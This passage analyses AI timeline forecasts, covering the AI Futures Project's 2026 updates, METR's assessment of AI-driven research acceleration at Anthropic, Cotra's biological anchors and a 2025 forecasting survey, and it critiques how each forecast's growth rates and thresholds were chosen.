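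### The updates of April and August 2026

The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts on a separate model, which it first published around the end of 2025. One of the model's milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

| Update | Main changes | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
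| April 2026 | METR's new tasks, a shorter doubling time, and a lower threshold for Kokotajlo | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Two further methods, based on the coding speed-up and on revenue | Slightly earlier dates |
| November 2026 | Evidence of faster progress at Anthropic | All the authors expected a "superhuman AI researcher", a more demanding milestone, in 2027 |

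AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened its estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 months for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one.

As a rough calculation, suppose the 80% horizon is one hour, a working year has 2,000 hours and the doubling time is constant. Reaching a three-year horizon takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old rate and 50 at Kokotajlo's new one. Lowering the threshold to one year cuts another 6 months. About three-quarters of the total reduction therefore comes from the change in slope.

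The slope revision also has better support than the lower threshold. Several newly measured systems had continued the faster trend, and forecasters could measure later ones to see whether it had ended. Kokotajlo's only stated reason for lowering the threshold was how impressive Opus 4.6 was. No one can check what horizon is required until an Automated Coder exists, so a forecaster can adjust the threshold to reach almost any date.

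The AI Futures Project acknowledged this weakness in August, writing that no one knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. Its new preferred method extrapolates the coding speed-up, assuming that the part above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a speed-up of 20 for an Automated Coder. The part above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes

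5 × log₂(19/1) ≈ 21 months

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Months until an Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Current speed-up of 1.04, his approximate lower bound | 44 |
| Current speed-up of 4, as in a survey of Anthropic staff | 13 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 |
| Required speed-up of 32, as in the full model | 25 |

The required value now matters much less, but the starting level matters a lot because no one has measured it well. The doubling time is also uncertain. In two surveys of Anthropic staff, seven months apart, the reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4. Taken literally, this means a doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened that to 3.5 months because the later survey concerned an unusually capable model, and Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to colleagues.

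They assumed that any exaggeration by staff was a roughly constant bias, which would not affect the growth rate. But the first survey's figure is a median for heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second's is a geometric mean, so some of the apparent growth may come from the change in sample and type of average.

The second new method relates revenue to a general index of AI ability and extrapolates both. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but they admit they may have been unconsciously biased. Lifland had also seen the simple speed-up model's output before setting his estimates for it.

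The August update graded AI 2027 again and put progress at 70–90% of the predicted pace. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier 65%, because the update dropped some predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which were among the worst misses. Leaving out predictions for dates long past is reasonable when estimating the current pace, but scoring the old list as well would have shown how much of the increase came from dropping predictions.

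The largest miss was in public attention to AI, which the forecasters had measured with a particular survey. They wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure, since AI seemed to them to have become much more prominent, but they left the low score in place. Switching measures would have failed the first test of a legitimate revision, because their only evidence against the survey was that its result didn't match their impression.

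### A steeper slope at Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The assessment used an internal index that combines many test scores. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main figures. The index rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

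Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

Some of the acceleration may also be a jump in level. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the index and suspected that it jumped when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger kind of model, and then rose at 1.63 times the earlier rate. He accepted METR's argument that a jump alone could not explain the data. But a forecaster who treats the jump as part of the slope will expect it to repeat every year.

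The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. METR's figures imply a similar factor of 1.72, since 80% of an increase of 0.9 is 0.72. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues estimated that this put actual progress five months ahead of AI 2027 on the quantity that had earlier scored so badly.

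Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. A result that unlikely is evidence against the model as well as its inputs. They looked for the fault in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

They kept only the model's simulated paths that matched the new estimate. In these paths, the median arrival date for the superhuman AI researcher, which would make human AI researchers unnecessary, was February 2027. Also requiring the paths to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May gave later dates, because this implied slower growth in the speed-up. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The early date depends heavily on one company's uncertain estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration from 1.3 to 3.

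The new forecast is useful because it covers the coming year and could soon be proved wrong. It assumes that companies do not deliberately slow down by much, which is sensible, but the forecasters will need to define a slowdown before they can use one to explain a miss.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra had made a longer-term forecast in 2020. She estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative" AI, with effects comparable to the Industrial Revolution, by comparing it with biological processes. Her anchors ranged from the computation a human brain performs while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations, to that of all the brains in evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹. She then asked when a developer could afford enough, given three growth rates:

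effective computation = spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Her median date was around 2050. Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of AI 2027, reviewed the forecast in 2026. He found that she had been close on spending and on computation per dollar, but had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year. The actual figure was about 200%, a threefold improvement. Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 150.

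This was a slope error that came partly from the metric. Cotra relied mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, halved every 16 months, or 0.75 doublings of efficiency a year. Progress on such an old and easy task turned out to be a poor guide to progress on the most advanced systems. Cotra also rounded the study's figure down to about 0.38, while a threefold improvement a year is 1.58 doublings. Her rounding accounts for a little under a third of the error, and the choice of task accounts for the rest.

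The growth rate had probably not changed after 2020. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that the computation language models needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. With better data, Cotra could have seen the faster rate when she made her forecast. She had named algorithmic progress as the input she was least sure of.

The threshold is harder to grade. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, partly because she had lowered her threshold for transformative AI. She now thought that AI could be transformative if it automated AI research, and that developers could train such a system with less computation. Her revision is the same kind as Kokotajlo's lower time horizon, and just as hard to test in advance.

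Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the forecast. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued in 2021 that the computation used by brains or evolution is a poor guide to what future AI methods will need. If he is right, correcting the growth rate does not fix the main problem. The blogger nostalgebraist objected that the model, though complicated, depended on one or two poorly supported numbers. His main example was the growth of computing hardware, which Cotra got roughly right, and algorithmic progress was only a secondary one. Alexander concluded that nostalgebraist was right in spirit. His review is useful, but he was judging a rival to his own group's forecast, which also depends on uncertain growth rates and thresholds.

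### The 2025 forecasting survey

A larger group of forecasters made errors in both directions. Respondents to the AI 2025 forecasting survey predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 would be 88%, but it was 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. A general tendency to overestimate or underestimate AI progress can't explain both errors.

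The revenue miss is hard to interpret because people dispute the baseline, the amount the companies were already earning when the survey began. If the baseline was 29% too low and respondents applied their expected growth to it, the level and slope errors each contributed a factor of about 1.4 to the twofold miss. If the baseline was right, respondents underestimated growth by the full factor of two.

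Private companies rarely publish exact revenue, and how revenue is defined matters when it is growing fast. Annualised revenue is the latest month's revenue times 12. If a company's revenue triples steadily over a year, its total for that year is about 61% of its annualised revenue at the end of the year. A forecaster who mistook the year's total for annualised revenue would start 39% too low, enough to explain almost three-quarters of a twofold miss. Rescoring the answers as growth rates from an agreed baseline, as Stoto did with population projections, would show how much the respondents had underestimated growth.
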